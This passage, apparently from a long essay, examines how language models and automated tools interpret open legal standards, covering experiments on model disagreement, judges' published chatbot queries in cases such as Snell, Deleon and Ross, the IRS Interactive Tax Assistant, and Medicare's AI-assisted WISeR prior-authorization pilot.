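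But the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. This is a serious limitation for open terms. Most people agree that a driver's speed, the weather and the traffic are relevant to reasonable care, and disputes are about how much weight each deserves. Arbel proposes using models as a kind of dictionary, which judges could consult and then openly depart from.

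The evidence on the meaning of particular words is mixed. In *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-4 with the best prompt wording predicted the majority view among people in 83% of the insurance disputes. A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint leaked through the floor, and the policy covered water escaping from an "internal source" such as a burst pipe. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

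The researchers think judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong about one time in six. Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with lay people at a similar rate on disputes from real American cases, but drew the opposite conclusion because the courts had not matched lay opinion any better. A larger test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with more than 800,000 queries, supports the sceptics. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* quotes a professor who says the test showed that models do not currently interpret texts as people do. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) also argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the models are not yet ready for judges' chambers.

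A court could instead ask a model how divided people are. Pruss and Allen describe a method in which a model estimates what percentage of the public would call a bus, a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle. Its estimates correlated well with a survey of 2,800 people. A judge given the answer "55% would say yes" would at least know that the case is borderline, which isn't clear from a plain "yes". But the estimate would still be a prediction, so Pruss and Allen's objection to judging by language model would apply to it too.

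### Measuring how open a principle is

Disagreement can also measure how much a text leaves open. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study the principles that companies write to guide AI systems. In one training method, a model criticises and compares possible responses using a list of such principles, called a constitution. Many of these principles are as vague as anything in a statute.

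The researchers had two kinds of panel judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. One panel was five open models from 2024 and 2025, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google. The other was a single model that answered 12 times, each time following a different interpretive strategy based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose.

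For each conversation, the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers, *D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gave answer *y*. With two possible answers, *D* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. If 11 of the panel's 12 interpreters say "complies" and one says "violates", *D* is about 0.41.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share exceeded 85% for two principles, one about equality and one about acting only for humanity's benefit. The models tended to read principles broadly unless told otherwise. Telling all five to use the same interpretive strategy usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles, but the best strategy varied by principle.

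He and his colleagues then had a small model rewrite five principles on which the 12 strategies had produced the most disagreement, and kept the versions that reduced the disagreement. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations that they had not used for the rewriting.

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
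| Respect privacy, family and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the versions, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones shown here. But the new principle on torture is weaker, because it only bans promoting torture, while the old one required opposing it. A soup recipe plainly complies with the new version, but a strict reader could say that it violates the original because it does not oppose torture. Much of the disagreement probably came from conversations like this, to which the principle was barely relevant, and the rewriting ended that disagreement.

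### Noise or legitimate disagreement

A method that rewards agreement does not distinguish a drafting mistake from a question that lawmakers left open on purpose. In the case of "business necessity", it would pick one side's reading. He and colleagues acknowledge that vague wording can help legislators agree and can adapt to change, and that reasonable decision-makers sometimes value ambiguity. They want to reduce ambiguity in AI training because it has no equivalent of an appeal court or a record of the legislature's debates, which help to control misreadings of a statute. This is a good reason to clarify a company's instructions to its model, but a much weaker reason to clarify statutes, which already have these safeguards.

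Disagreement between models could be useful. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that if a legal question allows several approaches, some or all of the models' different answers may be legally sound. On this view, a lawyer who gets three different answers from three models has learned that the question is open, and should examine each answer before discarding any.

The evidence suggests that changing answers are a weak sign that a question is open. If a model's answers changed because a question was open, different models should have changed their answers on the same questions. In the experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, all three models changed their answers on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The models' stability was weakly correlated (0.12 to 0.18), so most of the instability was specific to each model. But all 500 questions were hard, and the overlap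 might be larger in a set that also included easy cases, on which every model should be stable.

Models also disagree among themselves on different questions than people do. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, people's answers varied widely on what a city may charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while most models answered $50. On how long the government may detain an immigrant, people's answers were close together and the models' were far apart. The models' answers alone would suggest that the permit fee is settled and the length of detention is open, while the human answers suggest the reverse. Lawmakers who want to know how open a term is should therefore survey people as well as models.

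### How the choice of supplier can settle a standard

A model can be consistent with itself while disagreeing with other models, as in the advice on breaking contracts. If we treat each model's recommendations as answers to a single question, GPT-5 has a disagreement score of 0 and Claude Opus 4.1 has a score of 0.15. Combining equal numbers of answers from both raises the score to almost the maximum of 1. A business that consulted only one of these models would think the question had a clear answer, and would have no way of knowing that the other clearly recommended the opposite.

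This changes the worry about monoculture. If every benefits office in a country used the same model to decide what counts as "good cause" for a late application, they would probably all apply the same reading, but if each office bought its own system, an applicant's chances could depend on which supplier had won the local contract. The purchasing department would choose a system on price and security and, probably without realising it, also decide what "good cause" means in that office. Applicants already face differences between officials, but officials can explain their reasons to one another and change their minds.

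The meaning could also change without anyone deciding to change it. Waldon and colleagues note that companies keep changing the models behind their chatbots, so a court may be unable to repeat a query that a lawyer made a month earlier. They recommend that anyone who uses a model for legal interpretation choose an open one, record the exact version and settings, and try several models and prompts. An office that did this could at least test a new version on its old cases before adopting it, to see whether the new version applies "good cause" more strictly.

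Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice against several systems. Parties who expect to rely on AI could also name a "model of record" in the contract. This is sensible for a private contract because both parties agree to the model and can learn its tendencies before they sign. An applicant for benefits does not get to choose the model. Consulting several models would help the applicant only where they disagree, because the disagreement would give the office a reason to send the case to a person. Nearly all the models shared a default of 24 hours for a landlord's notice, so consulting several would not help in a case like that.

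## Court cases in which judges consulted AI

A few judges have asked chatbots about words at issue in real cases and published the questions and answers. Their opinions show how courts have used language models in practice, which experiments on invented or old disputes cannot show. But most of the words they asked about were not ones lawmakers had deliberately left vague.

### *Snell* and the meaning of "landscaping"

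James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline in Alabama, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap around the edge. When he was sued over a child's injury there, he asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The trial judge compared several dictionaries and decided that the work was not landscaping.

In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit appeal judges also ruled for the insurer, without deciding what the word means. Snell had answered "No" on his insurance application when asked whether his work included building recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

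One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before the court found this way to decide the case. Newsom (2024) could not draw a single test from the dictionaries. Requiring plants or other natural features would exclude a walkway, and requiring a decorative purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why and did not want to decide on instinct.

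A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that landscaping alters the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences as well as plants. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it can be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but answered that whether the trampoline counts depends on how you define the term. Newsom concluded that Snell's work "just might be" landscaping, though this had no effect on the result.

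An insurance company chose the word "landscaping" for a private contract and was not delegating its meaning to a court, so the case is little evidence of what happens when a machine interprets a term that legislators left open. The case does show why it can matter whether a model's answer reveals that a word is open. Courts generally read an ambiguous insurance term in the customer's favour, so a customer could win with Bard's "it depends" but lose with a confident narrow definition.

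Newsom later decided that only the first question had been appropriate, because a model, like a dictionary, should help a judge see how people use a word and should not apply the word to the facts. But the answer to a general question can leave out a meaning. In parts of the American South, a "toboggan" is a knitted cap as well as a sled, and Newsom's dictionary lists both, but ChatGPT gave only the sled. Newsom advises adding context to the query, but a judge who has never heard of the cap would not know to add it.

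### *Deleon* and the search for a common core

Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes in a convenience store, pointed a handgun at the cashier, and left about a minute later with the money from the till and $40 worth of stamps. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for robbery if anyone "was physically restrained", and the trial judge applied this increase.

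In *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the sentence on behalf of the same appeals court. Earlier decisions required the court to treat a victim as physically restrained whenever the robber leaves "no alternative but compliance". All three judges, including Rosenbaum and Newsom, thought those decisions were wrong and wanted the full court to reconsider them.

Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and combined the definitions. Newsom agreed with the result but pointed out that this method can fail, since nobody could work out what "white noise" means from its two words. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude. Claude's answer changed slightly when he asked again, which worried him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning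 ten times each, in a new chat every time.

The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found that they shared a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied either by bodily contact or with an object such as handcuffs. He came to find the variation reassuring. People in the street would not all define the phrase in identical words either, he reasoned, and he would take whatever their answers had in common as its ordinary meaning. The models' answers supported Deleon, but precedent required the opposite result.

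The models agreed about what Hart called the core but varied in the penumbra, where the borderline cases fall. A common core is least helpful in those cases, and the differences between the answers may matter most there. Two of Claude's first five answers listed blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, and two others did not mention blocking. Rosenbaum cites one case in which robbers blocked a victim's path and another in which a robber blocked the doors of a bank. A judge with a case like these might get help from one answer and none from the next.

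Other courts were divided over the phrase. Rosenbaum counted at least five appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving orders, four others that read the phrase as broadly as her own court's precedents did, and one that weighs five factors. The models' thirty answers showed no comparable split. The comparison is imperfect because the models only defined the phrase, while the courts applied it to facts, often under binding precedent.

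The drafters left this phrase partly open. The guideline's official commentary defined it as forcible restraint "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up", and "such as" leaves room for courts to add similar examples. This wording does not show that the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, wanted courts to decide whether pointing a gun is enough. In 2025 the Commission ended the disagreement itself by amending the guideline to require physical contact or confinement. That requirement is close to what the models' answers had in common, but the Commission, unlike the models, had the authority to change the guideline.

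### *Ross* and common knowledge about a hot car

The District of Columbia's animal cruelty law comes closest to a true standard. Among other things, it punishes anyone in charge of an animal who "unnecessarily fails" to provide "proper" food, shelter or protection from the weather. "Unnecessarily" and "proper" are probably vague on purpose, because the law covers animals of every kind and no legislature could list the right temperature and diet for each.

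In September 2023, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C), Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog before Ross returned. A trial judge convicted her. On appeal, the three judges in *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) disagreed about whether there was enough evidence. Shanker, writing for the majority, ordered an acquittal because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon showed signs of distress, and an animal control officer had testified that the dog "looked fine". Deahl dissented because he thought it was common knowledge that the heat would harm a dog left in a car for so long.

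Deahl tested this belief by asking ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions, and the answer was "very harmful". He then asked about the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C). The answer was that it depends on the dog's health, coat and access to shelter. Deahl argued only that a belief is less likely to be common knowledge if it is false. He did not treat ChatGPT as a measure of common knowledge, since it can also give facts that few people know, such as the name of the forty-first element of the periodic table.

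Shanker replied with another query, based on an earlier case in which the court held that prosecutors had failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car was worth $3,000 to $5,000, so an answer that sounded certain did not always match what the court accepted as proof. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it answered that this depended on factors such as mileage and condition. The judges had asked different questions about the same car, and each got an answer that helped his argument.

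Both judges asked about facts, not about what "proper" protection means, and applied the legal standard themselves. Deahl had already reached the answer ChatGPT gave him through common sense. His question about Cinnamon left out points on which the judges disagreed, such as how much shade the car had and whether the dog was already in distress. The majority insisted on evidence about this dog on this occasion, which a general answer about dogs in hot cars could not provide. Hart had a similar reason for wanting to leave some questions to a later decision-maker, who can see the actual case.

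The exchange is also mild evidence that models do not always give definite answers to open questions. ChatGPT was not told that one case was harder than the other, but it gave a firm answer about the hot car and a conditional one about the German shepherd.

Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of how both colleagues had used ChatGPT, since "this was no delegation of decision-making". He was more concerned about confidentiality. A judge who uploads the parties' briefs to a public chatbot, for example, might reveal who will hear the case before the court announces it.

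### When a judge may have handed over the decision

Howard's distinction between using a tool and delegating a decision mattered in a South African dispute about whether two children should stay at their private school or move to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled that they should stay, and that they could not be moved while their father tried to appeal. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a court's order. A judge can enforce the order in the meantime only in "exceptional circumstances" and to prevent irreparable harm, both open terms.

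The father's lawyers found 11 errors in the acting judge's references. According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, some quotations combined passages from different cases, and one case, cited five times, did not exist. Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026) adds that the acting judge cited the nonexistent case to support the finding that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable. If an AI system wrote that passage, it supplied part of the reasoning about an open term.

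In *FJL v TGO* (2026), Wright and two other judges agreed on appeal that the children should stay where they were for the time being. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case but did not find that the acting judge had used it. According to City Lawyer Magazine, this was because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond. Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

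Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, quotes the judge on delegation. She wrote that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view", and that a person has to hold judicial power, use it openly and answer for it. In her view, a ruling in which "the true decision-maker was a machine" would violate the constitutional right to a fair public hearing before a court. Her remarks are unusually direct, but later courts need not follow them because the result of the appeal did not depend on them.

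Milo, a lawyer, compares the problem with a case from his training. He had written the first draft of an arbitrator's award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to an assistant. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. It held that the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and he had directed and revised the draft.

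This is a sensible test for open terms, because applying them is largely a matter of judgment. A judge who has a model calculate a filing deadline hands over little judgment, but one who has it draft the paragraph explaining why harm is "irreparable" may hand over a lot. The test is hard to enforce, however, because a judge may sincerely adopt the view in a persuasive draft, and nobody else can see how much the judge thought about it first. Milo also mentions reports that a Quebec court set aside an arbitrator's award because his use of AI amounted to delegation. There too, invented cases revealed the use of AI, a clue that courts will lose as models invent fewer cases.

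American appeals courts have said little about the limits on judges' use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes a February 2026 opinion by Judge Edith Jones, of the federal appeals court that covers Texas. A trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI to help with a Texas election law case, though it was uncertain whether this was the case under appeal. Jones warned that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The quoted passage does not specify which uses would count as outsourcing.

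In August 2026 a federal judge in Nevada, Gloria Navarro, considered a more extreme allegation in *Phillips v. Parlade*. The plaintiff had sued a state judge for supposedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI, and argued that such a ruling was not the act of a judge. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that Navarro rejected this argument because deciding a pending case is a normal judicial function, whatever method the judge uses. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or was allowed to. Judicial immunity only protects judges from being sued, so a losing party can still appeal. But an appeal court sees only the ruling and its stated reasons, and may never learn that AI wrote them.

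### The dispute over generative interpretation

American judges often give legal words the meaning that ordinary people would give them, and Newsom argues that language models can help because they learn from text of every kind, from novels to comment threads. They are also cheap enough for both sides to use. He points out that dictionaries have weaknesses too, since readers rarely know how the editors chose and ordered the definitions, and judges seldom explain why they prefer one to another. He would use models alongside dictionaries and have judges publish their prompts and the answers.

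Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman call the method *generative interpretation* in a 2024 article of that name. They applied language models to a series of contract disputes and argued that the results were "good enough" for many cases in which courts now rely on more expensive methods. They also examined the probabilities a model assigned to different answers, which show more about its uncertainty than a single reply.

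Grimmelmann and colleagues object that such experiments have two gaps. The first is reliability, because small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse the answer. They compare this to a consumer survey with a single respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The comparison fits *Snell* fairly well, since Newsom asked each model each question once and admitted that he had given little thought to the wording. His thirty queries in *Deleon* partly answer this objection, but they all used the same wording, so they could not reveal the sensitivity to wording that Waldon and colleagues found when they reworded a question about the same phrase.

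The second gap is that even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. Asking a huge number of cereal buyers the temperature of the sun would reveal only what they believe. Newsom can answer that, unlike cereal buyers' beliefs about the sun, the text used to train models is at least relevant to the question, which is how people speak. But three models' agreement does not prove that people agree with them, because the models learned from much of the same text. A survey could check whether people do. Newsom considers surveys impractical for courts, and he is probably right about "landscaping" in one insurance policy, but one survey could serve many cases when a phrase affects robbery sentences across the country.

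Grimmelmann and colleagues also criticise the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write judicial opinions. In their view, he accepted the results because they sounded persuasive. People normally treat a judge's opinion as legitimate because they assume the judge reasoned from the legal materials to the conclusion, and a model can produce the same kind of text without reasoning that way. The experiments with federal judges weaken this contrast somewhat, since those judges also gave reasons that may not have been their real ones. Still, Newsom and Deahl explained how they had reached their views, and colleagues could hold them to those explanations.

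At a panel in September 2025, Harvard Law School reports, Newsom repeated that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the question presented in a case, partly because doing so feels wrong, a reaction he called the "ick factor". This limit would leave most deliberately vague standards to judges. A model can define "proper" as suitable, but every judge in *Ross* already knew that, and the definition does not settle how long a dog may stay in a hot car.

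In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber argues that textualists have no good reason to stop there. He imagines a new country in which a model called Judge.AI applies every statute and citizens can find out in advance exactly how it would rule. He contends that textualists ultimately value predictability, so they should welcome Judge.AI. But he stipulates that it interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy. That assumption makes sense for a speed limit of 55, but much less for a standard like "reasonable and proper". Legislators who write a standard have chosen to give up some predictability, and a textualist has reason to respect their wording.

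### What published opinions can show

The chatbots' answers did not determine the result in *Snell*, *Deleon* or *Ross*, so these cases cannot show how AI changes outcomes. Publishing the prompts was still useful, because it let Shanker respond to Deahl's query with one of his own, and let Lee and Egbert ask ChatGPT the trampoline question a hundred times and count the hedged answers.

Harvard Law School cites evidence that a growing number of American lawyers and judges use AI in their work, sometimes for the decisions themselves. The public usually finds out only by accident, for example when a judge gives an interview or cites a case that does not exist. Judges who publish their prompts are also probably more careful than those who keep them private. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often judges use AI or what they use it for.

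The most important use of AI for open terms would leave no trace in the opinion. A judge might ask a chatbot whether a three-month delay was "reasonable", read the answer and write the opinion without mentioning it. The judge would still have made the decision, but the answer could have influenced their starting point. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to survey judges anonymously or obtain query logs from court-provided AI systems.

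## Systems in use that apply open terms

Government agencies that build or buy a system usually leave records such as contracts, instructions and complaints, whereas a judge can consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The fullest records concern two American systems: an online questionnaire about tax and a programme that uses AI to review requests for medical treatment. In both, officials had turned much of the statute's open language into narrower questions or criteria before the software handled any cases.

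### A tax questionnaire

American tax law lets people deduct the "ordinary and necessary" expenses of carrying on a trade or business. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers a free online tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, that helps people apply this and other provisions. A user chooses a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool then displays a response (Cauble 2026). The tool is a rule-coded program, so IRS staff decided in advance which answers lead to which result.

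Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, trace the tool to a system that the IRS built in 2008 for its telephone staff. Until then, staff had looked up answers in printed publications, and callers with the same question sometimes got conflicting advice. With the new system, staff asked the caller the program's questions, entered the replies and read out the result. The IRS concluded that this made the advice more consistent, more accurate and faster. It opened a version to the public in 2010 and came to rely on it more as budget cuts made its staff harder to reach. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that the tool gets over two and a half million visits in a typical year. They also said that the IRS tries to include only topics that don't need lengthy legal analysis.

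The tool works well for questions such as when a tax return is due. Blank and Osofsky give a harder example, in which a car salesman wants to deduct the cost of a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree that he would take to become a manager at his dealership. One of the tool's questions is whether the expense is necessary to meet "the minimum educational requirements" of his trade or his employer's. He answers no, because the dealership has no official rule that managers need an MBA. After a few more questions, the tool classifies the cost as deductible.

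The courts have been less definite. In *Link v. Commissioner* (1988), the US Tax Court denied the deduction to a man who had worked only a few months between college and business school, because he had not yet established himself in a trade or business. In *Allemeier v. Commissioner* (2005), it allowed the deduction for a salesman whose work stayed broadly the same after the degree. The judges looked at each person's career in some detail. The tool's questions take yes-or-no answers, and none covers why a salesman wants the degree.

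Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, discusses a version of the example in which a recent graduate has just started a job at a large company. The tool asks whether the expenses were "attributable to a trade or business", and the graduate answers yes because they are already working. The man who lost in *Link* was in a similar position, and the legal question in his case was whether a few months of work had been enough to establish him in a trade. A graduate who clicks "yes" answers that question without realizing it.

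The tool therefore still leaves the open terms for the user to interpret, and the user usually knows less about the law than anyone else involved. A second salesman at the same dealership might notice that every recent manager had an MBA and answer that the degree is necessary. The tool would presumably classify the cost of his degree as nondeductible. It treats identical answers identically, but it cannot detect when two people in the same position have read a question differently.

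### Who pays for a wrong answer

If the IRS audits the salesman, the tool's answer does not bind it. He may have to pay the tax he thought he had saved, plus a penalty for negligence. A taxpayer can avoid that penalty by showing a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but the regulation limits this defence to a fixed list of legal sources. Blank and Osofsky point out that the tool is not on the list, even though "reasonable basis" sounds open enough to cover following the tax authority's own advice. According to Cauble, people misled by such guidance generally have little chance of legal relief.

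The tool's answers do not bind the government because courts have long held that informal guidance cannot change what a tax statute means. If the answers were binding, whoever wrote the tool's questions would in effect have settled the law on MBA degrees for everyone. Because they are not, the standard stays open and a judge can still decide the next case on its facts. The arrangement is harsh on taxpayers who trusted the website, because they bear the cost.

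Errors that lead taxpayers to overpay are less likely to reach a court, because auditors have much less reason to look for them than for mistakes like the salesman's. Blank and Osofsky describe a student with a university swimming scholarship, which requires her to stay eligible for competitions and perhaps to help with fundraising. Her parents ask the tool whether the scholarship is taxable. It asks how much of the money was payment for required services, they choose "All", and it answers that the scholarship is taxable. A 1977 IRS ruling treats an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student cannot take part, for example because of an injury. The parents might have had grounds to leave the money off the tax return, but the tool never asks about the terms of the award.

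Blank and Osofsky found these examples by comparing the tool's answers with statutes, regulations and cases. This method can show that misleading answers exist, but not how common they are or whether taxpayers would do better without the tool. Many users have no accountant, and without the tool they might have to guess or wait a long time on the telephone. The research ran from 2019 to 2023 (Blank and Osofsky 2025, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*), so the IRS may have reworded some of the questions since. In ten interviews at federal agencies in 2021, Blank and Osofsky found that the officials responsible for such tools were not fully aware of the problem. Some had put ease of use first, even where that hid differences between the guidance and the law.

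### Discretion that people never hear about

Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, lets people type questions in their own words and directs them to the relevant page. It is an example of how a system that only gives advice can reduce an official's discretion.

Blank and Osofsky imagine a permanent resident with a weak immune system who spent more than a year of the pandemic at a family cabin in Canada and now wants to know whether she can come home. Emma said that travel of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". The resident would naturally conclude that more than a year does. But border officers were deciding such cases individually, and a spokesman for their agency told a reporter that they considered how hard it had been to get a flight. A lawyer would probably have told her the general rule and then explained that an officer might make an exception.

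Writing a better answer for everyone is difficult. The same spokesman admitted that he couldn't promise people that everything would be fine, and a chatbot that encouraged travellers to count on leniency would harm those who did not get it. But if the woman stays in Canada because of what she read, the officer never considers her case. Officers keep the same legal discretion, but fewer people benefit from it.

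### From "reasonable and necessary" to a checklist

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Since 1965, its statute has barred payment for care that is not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. Congress did not define the phrase. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, issued a general definition in January 2021 and repealed it before it took effect.

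The phrase has instead acquired its meaning one treatment at a time. CMS issues national coverage determinations, which set out when Medicare pays for a particular treatment, and its regional contractors issue local ones. This is rulification by an agency, but it leaves some open words in place. Local determinations on steroid injections for back pain, for example, typically set a rule that the pain must have lasted at least four weeks, but they also require that it greatly affect the patient's quality of life or ability to function, which is still a matter of judgment.

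Until recently, Medicare seldom checked whether claims met these criteria before paying them. Contractors reviewed only a small percentage of claims in advance, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), and most treatments didn't need prior approval. In practice, the doctor who ordered a treatment usually decided whether it was necessary.

That changed for some treatments on 1 January 2026, when CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each of six states, a private technology company uses AI to help review these treatments. Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it.

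CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the companies to base their decisions on lists of required documents drawn from the coverage determinations, and to apply those lists "uniformly across all reviews". CMS maintains that WISeR does not change the coverage criteria. If the companies follow the guide, their software compares a patient's records with criteria that officials and contractors wrote earlier, rather than interpreting "reasonable and necessary" itself. It still has to apply any open terms in those criteria, for example by determining how much pain counts as greatly affecting someone's life.

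### A share of what Medicare does not spend

CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. The WISeR companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. When a company refuses a request, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the area and reduces that amount to account for the share of such claims that contractors were already refusing in 2025. It then pays the company 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality.

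Suppose Medicare spends an average of $8,000 on a treatment and contractors used to refuse 10% of claims for it. The company then earns $1,800 (8,000 × 0.9 × 0.25) for a refusal, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records, reports that a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, the company would still receive at least $1,620.

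CMS argues that other parts of the design discourage wrongful refusals. A company gets one payment per patient for each treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. It loses the payment if a later review or appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the programme. Doctors with at least ten requests and a 90% approval rate can earn an exemption from review.

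These measures work best against refusals that somebody will challenge. If the doctor gives up, the refusal stands and the company is paid. The incentive to refuse is most dangerous where the criteria are vaguest, because wrong refusals can be harder to identify there. If a company refuses an injection because the pain lasted only three weeks, and the records show five, any auditor can find the error. But an auditor may find it hard to call the company wrong for judging that the pain did not affect the patient's life greatly enough.

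### The people who can overrule the software

A licensed clinician must review every refusal before the company issues it. Virtix Health, which handles Washington state, tells doctors on its *WISeR Model* page that "No request is declined by technology alone." CMS does not require this review for approvals, so the software's mistaken approvals get less human scrutiny than its mistaken refusals.

Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. CMS tells reviewers to give priority in those discussions to the coverage determinations and the lists of required documents, though reviewers may consult guidelines from medical societies if they need more clarity. Reviewers thus have much more freedom to depart from the software's recommendation than from the criteria.

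It is uncertain whether reviewers use that room. EFF cites research in which AI recommendations often influenced the people who were supposed to check them. The most informative figure would be how often WISeR's clinicians reject the software's recommendations, broken down by whether the disputed criterion was precise or vague. If they almost never reject recommendations on vague criteria, the software's output determines the outcome in those cases.

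A doctor cannot appeal directly against a refusal of advance approval. To get an independent review, the doctor has to carry out the treatment anyway, submit a claim, wait for Medicare to deny it and then appeal. A hospital might take that risk with a cheap injection but not with an expensive implant. A low number of successful appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the refusals were right.

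### The first year of WISeR

Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records EFF obtained. Virtix refused more than it approved. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked two other companies about the programme-wide figures, and both referred the questions to CMS. Appeal totals would be even more useful than refusal totals, but the accounts of the released records do not include any.

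As a rough comparison, 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) cites figures compiled by the health research group KFF, which show that insurers in those three programmes refused between 12% and 18% of standard requests for approval in the previous year. Those figures cover all kinds of treatment, whereas CMS picked the WISeR treatments because it suspected that doctors overused them, so a careful reviewer might well refuse more of them. Some refusals in a new programme also result from missing paperwork. Virtix's rate is high enough to justify an investigation, but does not by itself show that the company read the criteria too strictly.

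CMS also had doubts, which it raised in letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona company, which had sent none, replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews.

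Even if that is true, a missing explanation is especially harmful when a criterion is vague, because the doctor has to guess what evidence to send. A doctor who knows that the company doubted how badly the pain affected the patient can send more evidence about it. According to Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals in Washington told their state association in a survey that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons. Only 16 hospitals took part, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, but their complaint about reasons matches what CMS wrote to Virtix.

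About a month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the missing parts were ready. It called this "the only path available". If it carried out the plan, every request for an injection in Ohio was approved for a time, while the company in Washington was refusing most of the requests it received. Local coverage criteria also differ, but this difference would have come from Innovaccer's unfinished software.

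### A comparison with other states

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* comparing the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises how much the use of different treatments changed.

| Treatments | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
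|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments covered by WISeR | −22% | −4% |
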